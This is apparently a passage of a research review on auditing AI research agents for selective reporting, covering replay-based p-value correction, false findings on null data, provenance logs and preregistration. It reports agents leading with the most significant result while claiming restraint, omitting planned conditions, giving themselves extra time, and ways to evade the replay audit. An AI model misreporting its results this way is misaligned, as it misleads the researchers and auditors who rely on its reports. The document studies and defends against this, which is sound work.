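Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a higher minimum wage affected employment. The agent estimates the effect for teenagers and for adults, then reports only the larger one. The p value for that group would have been valid if the agent had picked the group in advance, but it overstates the evidence because the agent chose after seeing both results.

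Gunsilius and colleagues describe the agent as a rule that picks an analysis partly at random:

*Q* = *A*(*D*, *ξ*)

Here *D* is the data, *ξ* is the randomness in the agent's replies, and *Q* is the analysis the agent reports. The prompt, language model, tools and settings are part of the rule *A* and stay fixed. An analysis *q* consists of a statistical model and a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Its p value, *p*, can vary with the dataset and is defined even for datasets on which the agent would have chosen a different analysis.

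If the null hypothesis is true and the test is valid, *p* is uniform: it is at most *u* with probability *u*. A reader of the agent's report needs the same probability among only those datasets on which the agent chooses *q*. By Bayes' rule,

P(*p* ≤ *u* | *Q* = *q*) = P(*p* ≤ *u*) × P(*Q* = *q* | *p* ≤ *u*) / P(*Q* = *q*) = *u* × *λ*(*u*)

where

*λ*(*u*) = P(*Q* = *q* | *p* ≤ *u*) / P(*Q* = *q*).

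This *λ*, the *selection multiplier*, is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks at least this favourable, divided by the overall probability that it chooses the analysis. Multiplying the reported p value by *λ* gives the corrected p value. For example, a reported p value of 0.03 with a multiplier of 2.42 becomes about 0.073, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

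In a simple example from the paper, an agent chooses between two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p value. It reports the first analysis half the time overall, but 97.5% of the time when *p* is at most 0.05. The multiplier is the ratio of these two rates, 1.95, so a test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 9.75% of the cases where the agent reports that analysis.

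### Replaying the agent on subsamples

To estimate the multiplier, the auditor needs the data, the original prompt, the agent and the program for the reported analysis:

1. Draw random subsamples of the data, using each unit (such as a person) at most once per subsample.
2. Run the saved program on each subsample. Those with a p value no higher than the original go into one group, the *tail*, and the rest into another, the *body*.
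3. Start a fresh agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt.
4. When each agent has finished, ask it to state its model and null hypothesis, and then whether they match the original ones. Differences in code or wording don't count.
5. Calculate the share of agents that chose the original analysis in the tail, *a*₁, and in the body, *a*₀.

For an original p value of *u*, the corrected p value is

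*u* *a*₁ / (*u* *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀).

The denominator is the agent's overall rate of choosing the analysis. Sorting the subsamples first saves money because favourable ones can be rare and the saved program is cheap to run. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished program.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. Drawing the same person twice would create duplicate rows, which an agent might notice and react to. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then changed the codebook to match each subsample.

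The subsamples also have to be much smaller than the full dataset. The agent's original choice suggests that the full dataset had features that made this analysis attractive, and large subsamples would share them.

### False findings on data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment-support programme with 2,000 participants. Each trial measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They encouraged the agent to compare outcomes and groups of participants, but also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

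Every significant main finding was false, and GPT-6-Luna reported such a finding in 97 of 99 usable reports (98%), GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 of 100, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 52 of 97 (54%).

The rates depend on the request and on how much freedom the agent has. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven language models a narrower task, again with no true effect. The models could change only which background information the analysis adjusted for, and had to say whether the effect was significant. After ten rounds in which they saw the estimate and p value, 11.1% of their results were false positives. When the models had to fix the analysis of each batch of data before seeing its outcomes, the rate was 6.8%. The rate for their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, was 7.5%, so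 not all of the excess over 5% came from searching.

Gunsilius and colleagues used only one model, GPT-6-Luna, to test their correction on null data. The data came from the simulated trials and from three published studies, in which they shuffled the treatment or invented one so that it could have no effect. The replay test in the table counts a finding as significant only if the upper confidence limit for the corrected p value is below 0.05.

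| Data | Datasets | Replays per dataset | False positives, agent's own p value | False positives, replay test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials | 99 | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Simulated trials | 99 | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real data, no treatment effect | 102 | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

The 5.1% is five datasets out of 99, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

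The replay test detected real effects less often than a test of employment chosen in advance. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test gave a significant result in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 78.8% for the test chosen in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99.0%.

Part of this loss occurs because agents rarely repeat the same analysis on an open-ended task. In the simulated trials without an effect, replays chose the original analysis on 10.1% of tail subsamples and 0.31% of body subsamples. Where the researchers could estimate the multiplier, its median was 19. In 19 of the 99 projects, no replay chose the original analysis, in which case the method treats the finding as not significant.

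### Immigration and the minimum wage

The method also works on published data where nobody knows the true effect. One application used the survey data on immigration and welfare that Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents. In the prompt, an invented researcher whose team worked with groups favouring more open immigration asked GPT-6-Luna to try a few reasonable approaches and lead with the most compelling finding.

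The agent ran the same regression for six welfare questions. In its log, it called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then presented the result for support for the unemployed first because "it has the clearest negative estimate". A 10-point higher share of immigrants was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (*p* = 0.0123).

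The researchers replayed the agent on 1,000 subsamples, each with 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the original analysis on 79 of 500 tail subsamples and 32 of 500 body subsamples, which gives a multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p value is 0.0299, and its upper confidence limit is also below 0.05. The agent had selected on the results despite its stated restraint, but the finding remained significant. The selection went against the client's interests, so the agent seems to have favoured clear results more than politically welcome ones.

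In the minimum-wage case, the researchers used data that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger collected for a 1994 paper on 410 fast-food restaurants. The restaurants were in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. The researchers prompted the agent to report the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant. The researchers replayed each of four agents about 3,000 times on subsamples of 150 restaurants.

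| Agent | Original p value | Chose it again, tail | Chose it again, body | Multiplier | Corrected p value (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 (0.042) |

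None of the findings from the three GPT models passes the replay test, because their upper limits are all above 0.05. Much of GPT-6-Luna's selection came from its choice of employment measure, such as headcount or full-time equivalents. It was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure when that measure produced the most significant result. A reviewing model that saw each replay's model, null hypothesis and code, but no results, judged 98.5% of the analyses sound. Because these analyses were individually defensible, reviewing their methods could not reveal the selection.

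Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually did not lead with the most compelling result. In its original run, it wrote that it had looked at about 30 results, but its choice did not depend on which looked best. A multiplier of 1 therefore does not mean that an agent ran only one analysis. Sonnet also mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its replays, which suggests that it sometimes recognised the data, but disguising the data changed the multiplier only to 1.01. Sonnet's 74 false findings in the simulated trials show that it is still susceptible to selection.

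### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents sometimes try to correct for their own searches. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p value by the number of tests. The Holm correction is slightly less strict, but it also multiplies the smallest p value by the number of tests. Gunsilius and colleagues counted such corrections among the false findings from the simulated trials.

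| Agent | False findings | Median number of tests the agent reported | Findings it corrected | Corrected value in the report's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 | 312 | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Many of these reports disclosed the search, but the opening usually gave the uncorrected p value. The agents never returned the corrected p value for their main finding. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports of false findings opened without any concrete reason to doubt the result.

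Putting the correction first would not be enough, because the number of tests depends on the search. A Bonferroni correction is valid if someone fixes the list of possible analyses before seeing the data, but agents count the tests they happened to run. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of its replays, it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26.

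Correcting for a longer list of analyses would not help either. The replays reported 129 different analyses, and correcting for just 38 would raise the p value to 1. The agent's own list was too short to guarantee a valid result, yet correcting for it still left the finding no longer significant. The replay correction gives a p value of 0.053 because it accounts only for how much the choice of this analysis depended on the data.

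An agent's own correction for multiple tests can also hide real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a true effect on employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and made no correction in the other nine. The effect remained significant in 30 of the 49 trials. It would have remained significant in 39 under a correction based on how this analysis performs when the agent selects it on null data. This comparison used new simulated datasets instead of subsamples.

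### What has to hold

The correction uses a multiplier estimated on subsamples to adjust a result from the full dataset, so the multiplier must not be larger on the full data. It could be larger if the agent responds to patterns that are visible among 2,000 people but lost in noise among 200. More replays would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. In the immigration study, 13 of 20 reruns on the full data (65%) chose the original analysis, compared with 16% of replays on favourable subsamples. Such a difference is acceptable if the ratio behind the multiplier stays the same, which is hard to verify. The false positive rates near 5% come from simulations whose subsamples were a tenth the size of the full data. The two applications used subsamples more than a third the size of the full data, so those rates may not carry over.

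The prompt must also be independent of the data. If a researcher read the first results and then told the agent to look only at women, replaying the revised prompt would miss the researcher's part in the selection. Replaying would also miss the selection if an operator ran the whole project ten times and published one paper. An auditor doesn't need a record of the search, but still needs the original prompt and has to trust the operator about how many times the project ran.

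Each analysis also needs a valid test. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 identified outliers in a dataset but still used linear regression, and reported an association that a rank-based test did not find. If an agent made this mistake on every subsample, its multiplier would be 1 and the false finding would stand. Two analyses can also match under this method even if they calculate the p value differently, so an agent could escape detection by trying several formulas for the standard error and keeping the most favourable.

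The auditor also needs the same version of the model. The minimum-wage results show how much the multiplier can differ between models given the same prompt and data. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, rerunning the task on its successor measures only the successor's behaviour.

Finally, replays cost money. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that a comparable analysis by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that rate, 3,000 replays would cost about $5,000 and take 750 hours of agent time, although the replays can run in parallel.

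### The agentic bootstrap

Miao and colleagues also use repeated agent runs, but keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their *agentic bootstrap* estimates how unusual a reported result is among the results of defensible analyses of the same data. For the question about immigration and welfare, they gave each agent a persona that was for immigration, against it or neutral. Twenty agents per persona each tried about 100 analyses, and the software logged all of them. After a methodological review, 4,392 analyses remained.

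The *m-value* of a reported result *t*₀ is

*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*₀, share with a result ≥ *t*₀).

A reported result has an m-value of 0.04 if 2% of the logged analyses gave a result at least as low. Miao and colleagues applied the measure to 897 analyses by 42 human teams, and 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams' results had been random draws from the agents' analyses, about 5% would have. Miao and colleagues consider the excess at the extremes consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, which could also make their results look unusual.

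The agentic bootstrap can assess work by people or by an agent that is no longer available. One set of analyses, which cost about $100 here, can be used to assess every claim about the same question. But the assessment depends on the personas, prompts and model that produced the set, so adding an extreme persona could make an extreme result look ordinary.

The personas may also stop influencing what agents report when the underlying model changes. In a repeat of the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 agents reported a significant result that fitted their persona. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did.

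The two methods can disagree because they measure different things. The immigration finding with a multiplier of 2.42 had an m-value of 0.23, computed from 811 analyses by GPT-6-Luna. The result was ordinary among the analyses agents tried, yet the agent was more likely to report it when it looked significant. Conversely, an unusual result can come from an analysis fixed in advance. The m-value does not measure the strength of the evidence against the null hypothesis.

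### Experiments that take days

In most machine-learning projects, replaying the whole agent would mean training its models again. If a project takes three days of computing, 240 replays would take 720 days of machine time. Replaying only the choice between finished experiments takes less computing. Luo and colleagues did this in their experiment with reversed test scores, but that experiment can't provide a multiplier because reversed scores are not what chance would produce.

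To estimate a multiplier, an auditor would need scores that vary as they would in real repetitions. The auditor could train each candidate with several seeds and save its predictions on every test example. For each replay, the auditor could then draw one seed per candidate and a random subset of the test examples, recalculate the scores and let the agent choose. Ten candidates with ten seeds each would need 100 training runs, but after that each replay would take only the agent's time.

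The auditor would also need a valid p value for the paper's claim to multiply, for example from a test comparing the new method with the baseline over several seeds. A single accuracy figure doesn't provide one.

This would cover only the final choice. During a search, different early scores could lead the agent to propose an experiment that nobody has run, and the auditor would have to run it or stop the replay there. A large library of stored results would make this less common. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) used 167,328 stored training results to evaluate how well agents choose their next experiment, but not whether they report selectively. Even with the better of two ways of dividing a fixed number of training runs, the audit could certify only 48.1% of the decisions as close enough to the best option.

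To replay the final choice, an auditor also needs the rejected candidates, or at least enough information to rebuild them. For long experiments, the auditor therefore still needs a record of the original search.

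## What should a pipeline record, and who can vouch for the record?

An audit based on logs can find only what the logs contain, and often the agent under audit wrote them. Logs can omit some runs, or someone can change them later. Technical tools protect well against later changes. Ensuring that the logs are complete is harder, because it depends on who does the recording and when the recording starts.

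### Ordinary gaps

Most gaps in the record have ordinary causes. A script overwrites one result by saving a second under the same file name. An agent runs a quick test from the command line, bypassing the experiment tracker. Or an agent writes "no improvement over three seeds" in its notes and deletes the output, so nobody can check whether three seeds ran.

Agents also make mistakes in records they keep themselves. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five projects in which a coding agent chose its own question, did the research and logged its work. In three of them, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after its session was compacted, and gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra time. Fujimura therefore took all times from the records of a separate agent that had started and resumed the sessions.

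*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and decisions. Separately, the application logs each of the agent's actions and stores a hash of every file the action touched. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The agent has no tool that writes to this log. Because both records refer to the same files, the application can mark a file cited in the notebook as current, stale or unverified.

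A hash can show that someone has overwritten a result file but cannot restore the old result, so the recorder also has to keep a copy. An application can log only what passes through it, so a script that starts many runs may appear in the log as a single command.

The K-Dense log also doesn't capture which library versions the code ran with. In a test on 20 research tasks, every set of outputs included this information, but the agent had written it. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose declared software the researchers could install. Only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 reproduced the original result. An auditor who wants to rerun an abandoned experiment will face the same problem.

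### Intact records and complete records

In an append-only log, people and programs can add entries but not edit old ones, so a correction is a new entry. A *hash chain* makes edits detectable. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If someone changes the third of twelve entries, every hash from the third onwards changes. Anyone who holds a copy of the original last hash can detect the change. The copy has to be kept where the operator can't replace it, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this.

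The system's developers state that completeness is not a goal. The system guarantees that recorded events stay unchanged, but not that every event reaches the recorder. A project with twelve runs can therefore have an intact chain of only eleven entries.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, try to narrow this gap. In their scheme, an observer program watches a run and produces a record *R*, which contains hashes of the code, settings and output, along with the reported metrics, hardware use and times. A service that the author does not control then signs it:

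*A* = (*R*, *σ*), where *σ* = Sign(Hash(*R*))

Anyone can check the signature with a public key. But each signature covers only one run, so an author could submit the signed record of the best run and omit the rest. Keita and Homan address this with *run anchoring*, in which the service registers every run made under the observer when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones. The final record gives the number of runs that took place and the number the author kept. Runs made outside the observer are still not counted.

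An operator who controls the code, data and records can fabricate a consistent history, so a record is only as trustworthy as whoever vouches for it.

### Records of discarded work

A complete list of runs would still leave the auditor to work out why the agent dropped each one. Yin and colleagues propose a small set of standard events that would record this as it happens. Anything an auditor might want to inspect, such as a program, a results file, a draft or a single claim, gets its own identifier and hash. Each kind of relation between these items has its own kind of record. For the invented image-classifier project with twelve runs, the records might look like this:

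| Relation | Question it answers | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Where did this come from? | Run 12's code is run 8's code without colour matching |
| Evidence | What supports this claim? | The paper's 81.2% refers to a value in run 8's result file |
| Evaluation | Who or what accepted it? | Version 2 of a checking script compared the two numbers and passed the claim |
| Steering | Who redirected the search? | The operator told the agent to stop work on learning rates |
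| Rejection | What did the system discard? | The agent removed run 9 from the results to report |

In the original example, the only sign of the last decision was the remark "use seed 2 from here on" in the trace. If the pipeline had recorded the decision as a rejection event, it would have a time, a rule and a link to run 9, and an auditor could find it with a search.

The log is append-only, and Yin and colleagues list five rules that it should always satisfy. For example, every final claim must have evidence, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. None of the five requires the log to show what happened to every experiment. A pipeline could satisfy them all and still log run 9 with no later event linked to it. The format could support a sixth rule, that every run must end in a claim, a disclosure or a rejection event.

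Yin and colleagues describe how to test whether such logs help auditors, but they have not yet run a test. They call granularity the hardest open question. It affects whether auditors can detect hidden selection, because a log that records five seeds as one item could conceal that the agent reported the best of the five.

Liu and colleagues propose an agent-native research artifact, a package that would accompany or replace the paper. It includes an exploration tree with separate node types for decisions, experiments and dead ends. The tree for their own paper has 94 nodes. One dead end records the hypothesis that cutting unnecessary code from the packages would raise a score for failure knowledge to about 80%. The code shrank from 56–104K to 20–36K per package, but the score stayed at 57.5%. The node gives this outcome and a lesson, and notes that an AI suggested the idea. Yin and colleagues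 point out that such a package is an end product, whereas their log records events during the project. A tree that an agent compiles afterwards can omit whatever the agent has forgotten.

XScientist exports a similar package. Its graph includes crashed, repaired and discarded experiments, and a correction creates a new object that supersedes the old one without erasing it. But Luo notes that an unmerged branch can still disappear if someone removes the only reference to it. The append-only rule applies only to changes made through the protocol's own commands, so an operator can bypass it by editing the underlying storage directly.

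Luo tested XScientist's checks on packages from 20 real runs of a small classification experiment and on six damaged copies of each package, with faults such as an altered metric or missing code. The combined checks rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 originals. Ordinary Git and a hash of the whole folder did equally well when they had an untouched copy for comparison. However, they could only list changed files, while XScientist identified the broken link or field. None of the six faults was a missing run, so the test does not show whether any of these methods can detect one.

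### Measures that count claims instead of runs

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures of how easily a reader can audit an agent's report:

- *Provenance coverage*: the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- *Provenance soundness*: the share of citations in which the source actually supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency*: the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
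- *Audit effort*: the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

None of these measures counts runs that no claim cites. In the image-classifier project, every number in the paper traces to a real run that supports it, so coverage and soundness are both 100%. Contradiction transparency comes closest to detecting the omission, because runs 8 and 9 used the same method and got conflicting results. But it only covers sources in the agent's own graph, so there is no conflict to disclose if run 9 is missing.

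A measure of omissions needs runs in the denominator:

run coverage = runs that the paper reports or discloses / all runs

The image-classifier paper accounts for three of its twelve runs, or 25%. The auditor still needs an explanation for the other nine. A low percentage isn't necessarily a fault, since two of the missing runs were a smoke test and a crash. The auditor has to get the total number of runs from a source other than the agent's graph, such as the billing records, which were the only evidence of run 10.

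A pipeline can require support for every claim and still discard evidence. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a paper only when every claim it retains has a valid chain from hypothesis to experiment to finding to claim. Before building a graph of these chains, the system runs small pilot experiments on several research directions and keeps the best-supported one. The published algorithm uses the pilot results to choose the direction but does not include them in the inputs to the initial graph. Directions that failed in the pilots are therefore absent from the graph that guides the writing, and the readiness test does not check for them.

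### Projects that tried stricter rules

*LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which researchers and AI agents worked together under unusually strict rules to study whether language models benefit from passing data through the same layers more than once. Each study began with a specification that the researchers wrote or approved. It set out which models to compare, how they were allowed to differ, what would count as an answer, and the computing budget.

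The launch program creates a record before a run even starts waiting for a GPU. The record fixes the code version and settings, along with hashes of the software environment and data. A run that crashes in its first second therefore still leaves an entry. Further rules limit what can happen afterwards:

- Nobody stops a run to save budget.
- Failed runs stay on record, and their computing time counts towards the budget.
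- The agents may repeat a run only after an infrastructure failure, never because its result looks wrong.
- Predictions that fail stay on record too.

The public record covers 482 runs in 12 studies over 36 days, including 31 runs that failed or someone killed. The ban on repeats would have ruled out the reruns in InnovationEval, where agents trained nearly identical models in search of a lucky score. The ban requires a judgment about which failures count as infrastructure failures, since an out-of-memory crash can be a finding about the method.

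A checking program then compares each run's recorded settings with the specification. It flags runs that match no planned model and planned models that have no run. The second check could have caught the four kernel experiments that Fable 5 planned but never launched, because it takes the list of expected runs from the plan, not the launch script. An extra seed for a planned model might pass because it matches the plan, so the ban on repeats has to cover that case.

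Eleven of the twelve studies registered predictions before the results came in. One prediction was that a rescaling step would lower the test loss by more than 2 thousandths of a bit per byte. With the first seed, the loss fell by 4.0 thousandths, so the prediction held as registered. Over three seeds, the average drop was 1.4 thousandths, which is within the noise. Registration did not prevent a lucky first result, but readers can see both numbers.

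Fujimura's agents worked with less human involvement. They had to commit each plan to version control before running the experiments that used it, and label each claim as exploratory or not. Across the five final papers, 54 of 83 claims were exploratory. Another AI agent reran each study from its records and compared the draft with the plan.

This comparison exposed selective reporting in two drafts. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates, and the draft omitted planned conditions that had given different results. In the other, the agent's planned controls with scrambled inputs produced changes as large as the real inputs did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its conclusion in such a case, but it did not apply the rule in the abstract. The agent corrected both papers after the review. Without the plans, the reviewer would have had much less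 reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Fujimura applied the same principle to whole projects by preregistering five and promising to report them all. After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to count an earlier pilot as one of the five, and did not run the last planned project. The paper reports this as a deviation. The change may be harmless, but readers can judge it only by comparing it with the original plan.

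### Committing before the result can exist

Preregistration works well when the data does not exist yet, because a psychologist who files a plan before recruiting participants cannot have already tried different analyses on their data. But an agent working with a public dataset can try fifty analyses overnight and register the best one in the morning. The timestamp shows when the agent filed the plan, but not whether it ran analyses before then.

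Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, solve this for studies that use a language model to label or generate data. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register the prompts, settings, analysis and a precise definition of which future models are eligible. They run the final analysis on the first eligible model to come out, so they cannot tune their prompts to that model before registering them.

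The team tested this with 11 configurations on two tasks designed to have no effect. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, using days with no intervention. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the team checked whether it did so again on the next model.

| Test | False effects on the earlier model | Did not recur on the next model |
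|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The preregistered test is small, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 42% to nearly 100%. Chance could also explain much of the diary result. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs, and a fair coin would reach that threshold 31% of the time. If every false effect had been luck, about 69% would have failed to recur. The protocol still works as intended, since it is meant to stop lucky results, but the diary result is weak evidence about whether a prompt that truly biases one model will bias the next.

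Someone who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model. In machine-learning research more generally, an agent could register a method and then test it on a dataset released later, though suitable datasets may appear less often than language models.

A scoring interface offers some of the same protection without the wait. The operator keeps the test labels on a server, which scores the predictions the agent submits. The agent cannot train on the labels, and the server logs each submission. The number of submissions helps readers estimate how much selection has inflated the best score. A stricter server would accept only one submission, after the agent had frozen its method.

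In the project on live concert recordings, an interface would have prevented the program from accessing the recordings reserved for the final test, but it would not have stopped DiscoveryAgent's system from downloading held-out data that was available elsewhere. The server also counts only submissions, so it would have no record of a branch that the agent abandoned after a poor validation score.

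### What developers release and what venues require

Few published systems provide a record that would reveal omitted runs. Ding and colleagues categorized what the developers of 24 runnable systems had released or disclosed.

| Released or disclosed | Systems, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 |
| Prompts | 17 |
| How the developers selected the reported results | 16 |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 |

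The last row counts seeds and traces together, so at most nine systems came with traces. A seed helps a reader repeat a reported run but does not show the discarded ones. The figure for selection is the least certain. When a second person coded ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two coders agreed on selection for only six, compared with nine for released files. Ding and colleagues also did not check whether the released code runs.

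Conferences mostly rely on what authors report about their own work. Keita and Homan reported in May 2026 that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires a checklist on training details, error bars and computing resources. The checklist's guidelines have also asked authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. This comes close to asking about unreported experiments, but nobody verifies the answer. Conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery offer optional badges for working code and data, which most venues evaluate after accepting the paper. Keita and Homan found no major computer science conference that ties a paper's numbers to an actual run in a way outsiders can verify.

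Optional schemes have had limited effect. Keita and Homan cite a review of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. In that review, 40% of the papers came with code or data, and 44% of those packages ran. Introducing committees to evaluate the packages did not significantly change how many were available or worked.

A requirement also needs enforcement, since most submissions to *Into the Unknown* lacked adequate records even though the benchmark required them.

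### The case for mandatory traces

If releasing traces is optional, the authors whose traces would look worst are the least likely to release them, so readers see mostly the cleanest projects. A mandate would also make developers record runs from the start, because overwritten results can't be recovered when a reviewer asks for them. The auditing model that Luo and colleagues tested caught about twice as many cases of post-hoc selection when it had traces and code.

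The most common objection is overhead, but storage is a small part of it. The logs and container files from the 312 repeated runs on flight delays came to 43 GB, or about 140 MB per run. Structured records take more work to design and maintain. Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking a report by hand can take more work than generating it, while a program can check a link in a provenance graph in milliseconds. They do not measure the total overhead for a working pipeline, so this is only an argument about where the savings should come from.

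Traces can also expose unpublished ideas, proprietary code or personal data. The proposals deal with this by separating an event from its contents. Under Yin and colleagues' rules, redaction hides the contents but leaves the event visible, so a reader can tell private evidence from missing evidence. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents and lets the operator disclose individual events. Keita and Homan's observer never reads the dataset. These measures let outsiders count the runs, but someone would still need confidential access to a hidden run's result to learn whether it contradicts the paper.

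Others doubt that anyone would read traces as long as the one from the nine-hour mathematics project. Yin and colleagues suggest recording identifiers and hashes for most items and full detail only for selected claims. A venue could similarly ask for a spreadsheet with one row per run, giving the run's purpose, its result and what happened to it afterwards. LoopTitan's spreadsheet would have 482 rows. The venue would consult the full trace only if the spreadsheet didn't match the billing records.

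False alarms are the most serious objection. If one paper in ten were flawed, most flags from Luo and colleagues' auditor would be wrong even if it had the full record. A venue that rejected papers because of these flags would mostly punish honest authors. It could instead limit automatic checks to facts that a program can establish, such as a run with no recorded fate, and ask the authors about what it finds. An answer like "Run 2 crashed because of a wrong file path" would settle the matter. Reviewers would also have to accept that good projects contain many failed runs, because authors who expect to be penalized for failed runs have a reason to run experiments where they won't be recorded.
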